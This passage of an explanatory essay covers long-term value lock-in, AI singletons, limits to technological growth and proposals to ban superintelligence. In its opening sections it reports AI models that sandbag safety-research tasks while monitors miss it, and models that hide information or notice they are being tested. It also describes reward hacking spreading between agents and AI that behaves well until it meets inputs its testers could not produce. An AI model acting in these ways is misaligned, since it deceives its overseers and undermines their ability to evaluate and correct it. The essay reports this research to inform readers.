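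Random errors are easier to deal with. If 101 copies each err independently 1 per cent of the time, the probability that the majority is wrong on a given question is about 10^-73. An institution that held a billion votes a second for a trillion years would almost certainly never get one wrong.

But if all 101 copies share a flaw that makes them give the same wrong answer to 1 per cent of questions, the majority will also be wrong about 1 per cent of the time, and adding more copies won't help. Finnveden and colleagues recommend using voting only against drift that is effectively random. For shared flaws, the institution would have to rely on testing, supervision and tools for reading an AI's internal computations.

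Current AI systems often fail together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid reported that agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Letting copies of an AI discuss a case before they vote is therefore risky. A secret ballot before the discussion might limit this contagion, but it wouldn't help if the copies shared the flaw from the start.

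OpenAI reported a flaw of that kind the same month in its GPT-6 Astra model, which quietly did less work when researchers presented a task as safety research. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the researchers compared tasks with identical technical content and changed only names, comments and documentation. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in the safety versions and 16 per cent in the others. The gap had been close to zero early in its reinforcement learning. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. But its monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment in most of the sessions that first worried its staff, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

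A panel of Astra copies would presumably share this tendency, and checking on other AI systems is the kind of work it affects. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap, so a panel of different models might have outvoted Astra. Identical copies of the original protect the institution best against drift, but they are also the most likely to fail together.

Tests don't reliably find such flaws either. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training that cut the rate at which the company's o3 model withheld or distorted relevant information from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Rare but serious failures remained, and part of the improvement may have come from the model recognising that it was being tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed during internal use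 in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed.

Finnveden and colleagues anticipated a version of this problem. An AI could behave well until it saw an input that its testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are easy to check but very hard to find. They suggest supervising an AI whenever such an input appears, and checking its internal computations for signs that it is trying to work out whether it is being tested. Present failures show that a singleton's builders couldn't assume that errors would be independent. They don't refute the claim that stability is feasible, because a singleton might spend centuries on its design, whereas companies now rush theirs to market in months.

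### Disasters and rebels

To have a 95 per cent chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a yearly risk of failure, from all causes, below about 5 in 100 million. Human civilisation probably doesn't meet that standard. Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction or permanent collapse this century. That is about 1 in a million a year, which is twenty times the limit and doesn't include the risk from war or rebellion.

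A civilisation of machines could be hardier than a human one. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly because the dust blocks sunlight for years and kills the plants we eat. Computers with nuclear power or enough stored energy could last until the sky cleared, and natural pandemics wouldn't affect them. The institution would also have plenty of time to spread to other stars before the ageing Sun made Earth uninhabitable.

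The remaining danger comes from people and from other AI systems. Many past regimes fell because soldiers or police changed sides. If loyal AI did all the essential work, the rest of the population couldn't bring the institution down by refusing to cooperate, so rebels would have to attack it. In principle, the institution could assign each person an AI to watch them constantly. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the output of the world economy. If the price of computing fell a hundredfold, which would take between 8 and 26 years at historical rates, the cost would fall to about 7 per cent of that output.

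They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. The institution would have to stop others from acquiring weapons that could threaten it, and from leaving to found a rival civilisation in space. It might also have to suppress ideas that could corrupt its AI, though they think this is unlikely. They are most uncertain about hacking. A single attack might do far more damage to a world that runs on one centralised system than to one that runs on many independent systems. The damage could be worse if the singleton had automated more of its police, army and courts with the same software.

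### Immortal rulers, designed citizens and binding treaties

MacAskill adds several ways for values to persist, some of which need no guardian. One is immortality. He imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference.

It's unclear how much immortality would do by itself. Caplan, the economist who argued with Hanson about growth, has called succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that without ageing, the average dictator would hold power for only four more years. Other threats to a dictator would presumably remain, but if loyal AI removed those too, immortality could matter much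 more.

An immortal ruler might still change his mind. MacAskill suggests that people might modify themselves to prevent this. A zealot could make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence could ever change his beliefs. A milder change could have the same effect. Someone who gives himself the desire to obey a certain teacher, and the desire to keep that desire, is unlikely ever to undo the change.

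People who don't want to live for ever could design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers can choose their preferences, and parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then rule without spies or prisons, because his subjects would have been designed to sincerely approve of him. Even without a dictator, if each generation gave the next its own moral views, the mistakes of the first generation able to do so might never be corrected.

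AI could also enforce treaties between countries that remain separate. The United States and China, for example, could agree on a text, build it into all their police and military AI systems, and let each other inspect those systems. If a president later ordered the army to break the treaty, the army would not obey. This would address the commitment problem in the military understanding of November 2026. However, each side would have to understand the other's AI well enough to find a hidden loyalty, and be sure that it had seen every system. If the signatories could do that and most of the world joined, the treaty might amount to a singleton.

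None of this has to be in place from the start. MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for a government that can secure its power for only ten years but uses them to find ways of securing it for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. Seventeen such periods add up to more than a million years. If the government has a 99 per cent chance of keeping power through each period, it has an 84 per cent chance of getting through all of them, but with a 90 per cent chance for each, that drops to 17 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance overall, the risk of failure in each period can be at most about 0.3 per cent. In the first decade this allows a yearly risk of about 3 in 10,000, thousands of times the limit for a constant risk. But the government would have to halve its yearly risk with each new period, and MacAskill's example doesn't guarantee that it could.

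### Competition, aliens and the end of resources

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, calls lock-in a weak point in his own argument that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he agrees that technology could remove many of the old causes of change, such as death, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to see what is going on. He is less sure that it could remove competition between societies, because however well a government controls its own people, another government can still attack it or bargain under the threat of attack.

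He gives three reasons why such competition might end. Whoever first automates research might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit themselves to respecting the borders. Or settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. If none of this happens, he thinks competition itself could make the future predictable by filling the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive minds. A third possibility is that people deliberately preserve freedom and diversity, and the future stays open. He says he is "far from confident" in his thinking on the subject.

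A singleton has no serious rivals by definition, so this doubt applies mainly to whether one would form and whether it could stay united. Staying united would be hardest in space, where a colony a thousand light years away would wait two thousand years for an answer from headquarters. Finnveden and colleagues reply that colonies with the same stable values would not need constant orders, and that they could carry identical rules for settling any differences when they met. This requires that the colonies' AI not drift from those values either, and nobody could send help in time if it did.

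Karnofsky, and Finnveden and colleagues, also give a reason to expect lock-in eventually, even if few people want it. A society that avoids lock-in this century may still choose it later, and once it does, it may never get out. If the chance of entering such a state were 1 in 1,000 each year, a society would have a 63 per cent chance of entering it within a thousand years and would be nearly certain to do so within ten thousand. People could lower the annual chance by building institutions to prevent lock-in, but institutions that kept it very low for ever would themselves make one feature of the future permanent.

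Even a perfectly loyal and well-defended institution would face limits from outside. It might meet an alien civilisation that was already stronger. According to the models that Finnveden and colleagues consider best, such a meeting is probably billions of years away, and even then the institution might keep its territory if territory were easy to defend. The universe will also eventually run out of usable energy, and an unforeseen physical event could end everything sooner.

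Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, and that their arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent. They consider their claims about storage and outside threats solid, and are somewhat less certain of those about alignment and drift. They are most confident about a few million years on Earth, because an institution could stay stable that long by giving up all growth and new technology, and its AI would have little to learn in a world where nothing changes.

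## Whether technological progress could run out

A ruler who gave up growth could halt technological progress. Progress could also stop without anyone deciding to stop it, for reasons that have little in common.

Technological progress could end in completion, also called technological maturity. It could also end earlier, through exhaustion, with many possible inventions still undiscovered because finding them cost too much or too few researchers remained to look. A third possibility is collapse without recovery, in which a catastrophe wrecks industry and the survivors never rebuild it.

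Exhaustion and collapse need not be permanent. An exhausted society could start inventing again if it found more researchers, and the survivors of a collapse could relearn how to make steel and electricity.

### Whether technology can be completed

The best-known argument for completion is the Technological Completion Conjecture, from Bostrom's paper on the future of humanity. It states that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. By "technology" he means any useful information that people pass on, so the word covers double-entry bookkeeping and rules of debate as well as machines.

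The idea behind the conjecture is that the order of research doesn't matter in the long run. If nobody funds work on artificial wombs for five hundred years, biologists studying other things will still learn a great deal about cells and hormones, and a small clinic might then be able to build a womb in a year. Bostrom expects people to reach neglected capabilities either by an indirect route or because general progress makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

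He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. One is that a technology might be consistent with physics and the available materials but so difficult that no effort, however long, would produce it. For example, a protein 200 units long, made from the usual 20 amino acids, has about 10^260 possible sequences. If only one of them did a certain job, and near misses did nothing, trial and error would never find it. A better theory of proteins might, so this is a serious problem for the conjecture only if some important capability has no such shortcut.

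The conjecture would also be false if people could develop some important technology but never did, even though research continued. This could happen if every generation found the technology repugnant, or if a ban on it lasted forever. This seems the weaker objection for anyone interested in a general stall, since a civilisation that had everything except one forbidden weapon would still have almost nothing left to invent.

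Someone could also accept the conjecture and still not expect technological maturity, because the conjecture applies only if research continues. Bostrom treats this as a separate doubt. A society that runs out of researchers or loses its industry does not meet that condition, so its failure to reach maturity would not refute the conjecture.

We can know something about a mature technology in advance. The engineer Eric Drexler has used the term "theoretical applied science" for using simulations and established physical laws to study machines that nobody can yet build. A physicist might, for example, calculate the strength of a material decades before anyone makes it. Such work can identify some of the abilities a mature civilisation would have, but not all of them, so we can't use it to measure how close we are to having them all. Even two civilisations with identical, complete technology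 could live very differently, because their laws and tastes would affect which abilities they used.

### Growth and the number of atoms

The conjecture doesn't include a date, but in *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky develops Hanson's argument about atoms to get a rough deadline from compound growth. He assumes growth of 2 per cent a year, about the recent rate in the richest economies, which doubles output every 35 years. After 8,200 years, output would be about 3 × 10^70 times today's. On his high estimate of 5.4 × 10^69 atoms in the galaxy, each atom would have to support about six of today's world economies. We couldn't fetch atoms from other galaxies in that time, since even light couldn't make the trip.

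Slower growth only postpones the problem. At 1 per cent a year, output would reach the same multiple in about 16,000 years, and at 0.1 per cent in about 160,000 years. Both periods are short compared with the million years or more that people discuss for a stable singleton.

Energy would run short sooner. According to an estimate Karnofsky cites, energy use growing by 2.3 per cent a year would equal the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years. Scientific American's *Growth Has an Expiration Date* adds that waste heat would make the Earth's surface hot enough to boil water in a little over 400 years. This warming would not depend on carbon dioxide, so switching to fusion would not help. Moving industry into space would protect the Earth for longer, but the output of the stars would still limit energy use.

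Caplan's reply to Hanson applies here too, since people don't measure wealth in atoms. For example, singing a great song takes no more air than singing a bad one. If people keep finding better uses for the same matter, the value they get from each atom might have no limit.

Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, accepts that multiple world-size economies per atom are possible and tries to show how strange that would be. Suppose someone invents an experience so good that the market values it at 10^85 dollars, which is 10^71 times the world's present annual output. One person having it would be enough, because a person contains only about 10^28 atoms. But a risk-neutral person who valued the experience that highly would accept almost certain death for one chance in 10^71 of having it. If as many people took this gamble as there are atoms in the galaxy, most likely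 all of them would die without winning.

He then tries a more generous calculation. He assumes, absurdly, that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that for every atom in the galaxy there is a person living a whole year of such seconds. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds (Karnofsky says ten times as many, which hardly affects the result), so the total would be about 3 × 10^77 times today's annual output. Growth of 2 per cent a year would reach that in about 9,000 years. After 1,200 more years of the same growth, each of these people would need a year 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

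Karnofsky concedes that this is not proof. He asks why anyone would expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to last another ten thousand years. He thinks that if people ever understood what they valued well enough to create so much of it, they would quickly rearrange the galaxy's matter and get close to the limit, rather than improve by 2 per cent every year.

Bostrom's remark about cyclical history suggests that technological progress has a limit. A closed system with a finite number of possible states must eventually either settle into one state or start repeating. Even if the number of states is infinite, the number that anyone could tell apart may be finite. By the same reasoning, if a fixed amount of matter allows only finitely many distinguishable lives, then one of them is the best by any fixed standard. However, the atoms of even one human body can be arranged in vastly more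 than 10^71 ways, so this argument doesn't show that we are close to reaching the best life.

The reply about value is also a weaker argument for continued technological progress than for continued economic growth. Suppose that composers a million years from now write better music every century for the same instruments. Their listeners grow richer in a real sense, even though technology has stalled completely. The reply counts against technological completion only if the extra value has to come from new capabilities, such as redesigned brains, and physics would eventually limit those capabilities.

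### Running out of ideas or researchers

Technology could stall long before it reached any such limit. Economists study this possibility with an equation for the production of ideas:

growth rate of technology = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which we can think of as how much an hour of work produces. L is the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that converts their efforts into growth. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth, and if it is lower, they produce less than that because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is 0, the same number of researchers can sustain the same growth for ever. If β is 3, each doubling of technology cuts the growth they produce to an eighth, so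 if λ is 1, a country that needed 1,000 researchers for 2 per cent growth now needs 8,000.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. It was falling in every area they examined, from computer chips to crops and medicine. The number of transistors on a chip had kept doubling about every two years, but a doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity was halving about every 13 years.

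Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year, which gives a β of only about 0.2 for chips. For the whole US economy, β was about 3.

One objection is that constant percentage growth is a demanding standard. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, so doubling the number meant adding 2,300 more. Doubling it today means adding billions, and a researcher who contributes to that may well achieve more than her predecessor did. This is true, but the question of whether growth can continue is about percentages. A harder objection to answer is that productivity might have fallen for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of ideas. Researchers who spend half the week applying for grants will also look less productive, but that problem can be fixed.

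If research gets harder and the number of researchers stays constant, growth slows but never ends. If growth starts at 1 per cent a year, with a β of 3 and a λ of 1, technology would be 3.1 times as productive as today after a thousand years, 6.7 times after ten thousand years and about 31 times after a million years. Growth would fall to about 0.03 per cent a year by the end of the first thousand years. Technology would have no ceiling, but it would count as stalled because nobody would notice any change in a lifetime.

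A shrinking population does produce a ceiling, as Jones showed in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). Suppose the number of researchers falls along with the population at a constant rate η (eta), so that after t years it is L₀ · e^(−ηt), where L₀ is today's number. The equation for ideas becomes:

dA/dt = θ · L₀^λ · e^(−ληt) · A^(1−β)

Multiply both sides by A^(β−1) and integrate from today, when technology is at A₀:

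(A^β − A₀^β) / β = θ · L₀^λ · (1 − e^(−ληt)) / (λη)

Today's growth rate, g, is θ · L₀^λ · A₀^(−β). Substituting this gives:

(A/A₀)^β = 1 + (βg/(λη)) · (1 − e^(−ληt))

As the years pass, the exponential term shrinks to nothing, and technology approaches a maximum, A*:

A*/A₀ = (1 + βg/(λη))^(1/β)

If β = 3, λ = 1 and g and η are both 1 per cent, the expression in brackets is 4. Its cube root is about 1.59, so technology would never get more than about 59 per cent above today's level. Most of the gain would come in the first century. Technology would be 43 per cent above today's level after 100 years and 53 per cent above it after 200.

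The table gives the ceiling for other values, as a multiple of today's technology, with g at 1 per cent and λ at 1.

| | Population falls 0.5% a year | Falls 1% a year | Falls 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 (US economy) | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| β = 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| β = 0.2 (computer chips) | 5.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

If the population fell by 1 per cent a year, technology would never exceed about 2.7 times its present level, even if ideas never got harder to find. This is because a shrinking population can do only a finite amount of research, even over infinite time.

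Hanson reaches a similar forecast with a simpler argument. In his blog post *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, he argues that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy, and that firms and governments have long tried to raise it by other means with little success. World output has doubled about every 24 years since 1980, but he expects population to peak in about 30 years because of falling fertility. The economy would then shrink, and innovation would "grind to a halt". In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he writes that his default forecast used to be fast growth in an integrated world, but that he now expects an economic decline and innovation pause of several centuries, starting in about 40 years.

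If the rate of innovation falls by 1 per cent a year from its peak, all the innovation in the rest of history adds up to about a hundred years' worth at the peak rate. A reader commenting on Hanson's *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate* objected that fewer people would innovate more slowly but would not stop. That is true of any single year, but the total would still be limited, so technology would hardly advance over the long run.

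The premise that fertility will stay low has some support. According to the newsletter *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #21*, two-thirds of people live in countries where fertility is below the replacement level. It also reports Mike Geruso and Dean Spears's finding that in the 24 countries where women have ended up with fewer than 1.9 children each on average, no later generation has returned to replacement. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, in an interview summarised by The Freedom Frequency, says the decline has accelerated sharply in the past decade, and lists fewer scientists and inventors among its harms. The economist David Weil is less worried. He estimates that even a dramatic fall in fertility would reduce long-run consumption by less than 10 per cent, because although a smaller workforce has more retirees to support, it needs less new capital. Jones's ceiling arises for a different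 reason, because fewer people produce fewer new ideas.

A larger share of people could also go into research. If the share rose tenfold overnight, the ceiling in the worked example would nearly double, from 1.6 times today's technology to about 3.1, but a society could make such an increase only once.

Depopulation alone looks more likely to cause a long pause in technological progress than a permanent stall. A population of eight billion declining by 1 per cent a year would be down to one person in about 2,300 years, so before then it must either stop falling or die out. Hanson expects it to rise again, and it might, if the groups that have large families keep having them. A stall would last longer if the population settled at a constant size while ideas kept getting harder to find.

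### Collapse without recovery

Karnofsky counts collapse as a third possibility, alongside stagnation and explosive growth. A war or an engineered pandemic might damage civilisation so badly that it never regained today's rate of growth. Baum and colleagues also distinguish the permanent loss of advanced civilisation from extinction, since people might survive for a very long time without factories or laboratories.

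It is much less clear that the loss would be permanent than that it could happen. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and has led to industry once. Survivors would have advantages that the first farmers lacked, including domesticated crops, scrap metal, and perhaps some books and the knowledge that machines are possible. But their predecessors would have already burned the most accessible coal and oil. Without that fuel, survivors might have to go straight from wood and water power to something like solar panels, which are hard to make without existing industry.

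But they would have a lot of time. If the chance of rebuilding industry were only 1 in 1,000 each century, the chance of failing for a million years would be about 1 in 22,000. A collapse would be permanent only if something kept the chance of rebuilding very near zero, such as a ruined climate or a fuel shortage that no technique could overcome.

In October 2026, Hanson wrote that civilisations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless we find gentler ways to make cultures adapt. Bostrom's argument against recurrent collapse applies here too. The faster people can develop technology during a recovery, the better their chance of escaping the cycle before the next fall.

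### When AI does the research

L in the equation for ideas does not have to be a number of people. If AI systems can do a researcher's work, the supply of researchers depends on chips and electricity rather than births. Two reports from November 2026 contain evidence on how far this has gone.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and examined data on its unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as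 fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the present speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The same article reports that other analyses of the scores put the speed-up anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and at 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the general improvement. Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

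OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its AI agents complete research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

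The speed-up in OpenAI's results was much smaller than in Anthropic's. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), frontier models gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of the capability index from August 2025. That is about 17 per cent faster than the trend of 14 points a year since late 2024 estimated by Epoch AI, the research group that created the index.

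People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes Claude as matching skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but being well behind them in choosing goals.

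This helps explain how individual researchers can feel enormously faster while the company as a whole speeds up much less. Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimate that they are about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these quick survey answers little weight. Even if they were correct for half of the work, and AI did nothing for the other half, the whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast, and infinitely fast AI could at most double the overall speed. Commenters on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR discuss the same limit for coding. This limit disappears only when AI can do the remaining work too, which is why progress in choosing research directions matters so much.

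If that happens, the argument for exhaustion becomes much weaker. If the amount of AI research doubled every year, then with a β of 3 and a λ of 1, technology would settle into doubling every three years, whatever happened to human fertility. Better technology could also feed back into research by making AI researchers better and cheaper. If a 1 per cent improvement in technology increased the amount of research by more than β/λ per cent, growth would keep accelerating. That threshold is 3 per cent with the β for the whole US economy, but only 0.2 per cent with the β for chips, so such feedback seems more likely to begin in computing than in the economy at large. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a simple extrapolation of METR's results puts AI that can improve itself without human help less than a year away.

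METR's evidence concerns AI, however, and most technology is not AI. Researchers running a drug trial still have to wait for patients to get better or worse, and a test reactor still has to run. Fields like these might keep a β close to 3 and gain little from fast thinking alone. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop AI progress itself in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident that it found them all.

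Faster progress would also bring completion sooner. If AI raised growth from 2 to 4 per cent a year, the world would reach Karnofsky's limit of atoms in about 4,100 years instead of 8,200. He calculates that output could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20 years. Someone who expects AI to cause explosive growth should therefore expect a stall soon afterwards, by historical standards.

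The stall might still come before technology was complete. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that computing power could become a tighter constraint on research as other bottlenecks ease. In the long run it would have to. If research doubled every year, within about two and a half centuries it would need more atoms than the galaxy contains, unless each atom could support ever more computation. Once a civilisation had devoted all the matter and energy it could spare to research, the number of researchers would stop growing. Technology would then advance slowly, as it does with a constant human population, though from a far higher level. The researchers might never find out whether the inventions they lacked were impossible or would take another billion years.

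## Whether technological progress could be halted on purpose

A deliberate halt is a decision to end the growth of technological capability, backed by enough agreement or force to last. For example, a world council might let engineers copy and repair existing machines but imprison anyone who designed a new one. Most proposals are milder, such as a pause, a ban on one technology, or slower progress. A pause comes with some way of ending it. In July 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different species, and scientists resumed them the next year under new safety rules. A ban on one technology, such as CFCs, lets all the others advance. Slowing progress only postpones its results.

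Hardly anyone campaigns for a general halt, so the evidence comes mostly from pauses and narrow bans. These are easier to maintain than a general halt would be, because people give up less and enforcers have less to monitor.

### What a defector gains

Assadi names three conditions that could stop competition from determining the future. A world government could ban an advantageous practice, separate states could coordinate closely enough to prevent it, or a strong defensive advantage could let each state ignore what its neighbours do. Only the first two could halt technological progress worldwide, because a defensive advantage would protect a country that had stopped inventing but would not stop other countries from continuing.

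A deliberate halt to technological progress would have to bind everyone able to defect, for as long as it was supposed to last. If one country secretly kept improving its technology by 2 per cent a year, it would be twice as productive as its neighbours after 35 years and seven times as productive after a century. The neighbours might find out and restart their own research, but that would also end the halt.

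Suppose ten powers could restart research, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of doing so without being stopped. If these chances are independent, the halt has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. The halt would have an even chance of lasting a thousand years if each power's yearly chance were about 1 in 14,000. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a rumour that one power was cheating would tempt the others to cheat.

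### Why some halts might hold

A few technologies are easier to restrict because they depend on something scarce. A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, so inspectors can concentrate on the plants that make these materials. Training the most capable AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few factories can make. But a halt to all technological progress could not be enforced through a bottleneck like these, since people can invent things with ordinary tools.

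Fear might also lead rival countries to agree to a halt. The British MP Alex Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that no one could control a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods, not even the country that built it. If he is right, a government that understood this would see nothing to gain from breaking the agreement.

However, governments would have to agree about the danger. Suppose each of them counts a superintelligence it controls as a gain of 1, one that escapes as a loss of 10, and having none as zero. A government with these values should build one if it puts the chance of escape below 1 in 11. If nine governments put that chance at 30 per cent and a tenth government puts it at 5 per cent, the tenth will build one. Bostrom and two colleagues have called this the unilateralist's curse. A government that expects a rival to build one has even less reason to hold back.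 The argument also does not apply to inventions that pose no danger to their inventors, such as a better engine or a hardier wheat.

Loyal AI could make a halt much easier to enforce, just as it could help a singleton watch its subjects. But people would have to develop such AI first, so a civilisation that halted early enough to avoid dangerous AI would have to rely on human inspectors.

### Guns, clones and reactors

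Tokugawa Japan is the best-known example of a country turning away from a weapon. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. After unifying the country in the early 1600s, the Tokugawa shoguns restricted who could make and own guns. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin presented this as proof that a society can choose to abandon an advanced technology.

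Later historians have corrected the story. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes farmers using guns against the animals that ate their crops, and the lords also kept guns in their armouries. But the guns nearly stopped improving. Japanese gunsmiths were still making matchlocks, which are fired with a burning cord, long after European armies had given them up.

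This restraint lasted for a little over two centuries, from the end of the last big rebellion in 1638 until American warships arrived in 1853. In that time the shoguns faced no serious war at home, and the sea and their limits on foreign trade kept outsiders away. The shoguns had also restricted the building of large ships, but they lifted that restriction within months of the Americans' arrival. Japanese lords then bought modern rifles from abroad, and in 1868 an alliance of them overthrew the shogunate. The United States, which the restraint had never bound, brought it to an end, as we would expect from the argument from defection.

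Human cloning is a more recent example. In 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many countries then banned cloning children, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Almost thirty years after Dolly, nobody is known to have produced a cloned child, even though there is no world government to enforce a ban and Chinese scientists have cloned monkeys.

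Whether societies can deliberately halt a technology has hardly been tested. Human cloning is an easy test, because a country that cloned people would gain no military or economic advantage. After many failed pregnancies, it would get ordinary babies who took twenty years to grow up. Biological weapons were a harder test. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against them, which had no inspection system, and then ran a huge secret programme until the country's final years.

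Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. As a result, they have more illness and lose working hours, but no rival has conquered them or forced them to change course. Apparently, countries can at present hold back a technology even when doing so harms them considerably.

He doubts that this will last. One of his reasons is that technology now changes too fast for competition to weed out practices that are inefficient at any given level of technology. If technology stopped changing, competition would have time to do so. If he is right, a halt agreed between independent states would gradually remove one of the conditions that let states hold back without being outcompeted. States that kept the agreement to their own disadvantage would slowly lose ground to those that found ways around it.

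### Proposals to stop superintelligence

The most prominent recent proposals for restraint concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at most mental tasks. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing it. Nearly 65,000 people signed, including eight Nobel laureates, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. These conditions have no deadline, so the prohibition could be brief or permanent.

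*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out how governments might enforce a ban on developing superintelligence. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the amount of computation anyone could use to train a model, and would track AI chips to check that nobody exceeded the cap. It would also outlaw research that led towards superintelligence or made cheating harder to detect. According to the paper, the agreement would work if governments adopted it today, but advances in AI could weaken it.

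The research ban matters because a cap on computation becomes less effective as methods improve. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that once took 10^25 operations to train would take only about 10^22 after ten years. Far more people could afford to train it, and inspectors would find the training harder to detect.

In Britain, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government in January 2026 whether it planned to propose an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The bill would have restricted one input to AI that is hard to hide, but only within the United States.

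Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules, so a government that opposed AI could prolong it by leaving posts unfilled.

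*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include AI that only matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the permanent ban would also cover AGI. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also pursue a worldwide ban through agreements and export controls. The bills are still in committee, and the Trump administration has ruled out even mandatory licensing of new models.

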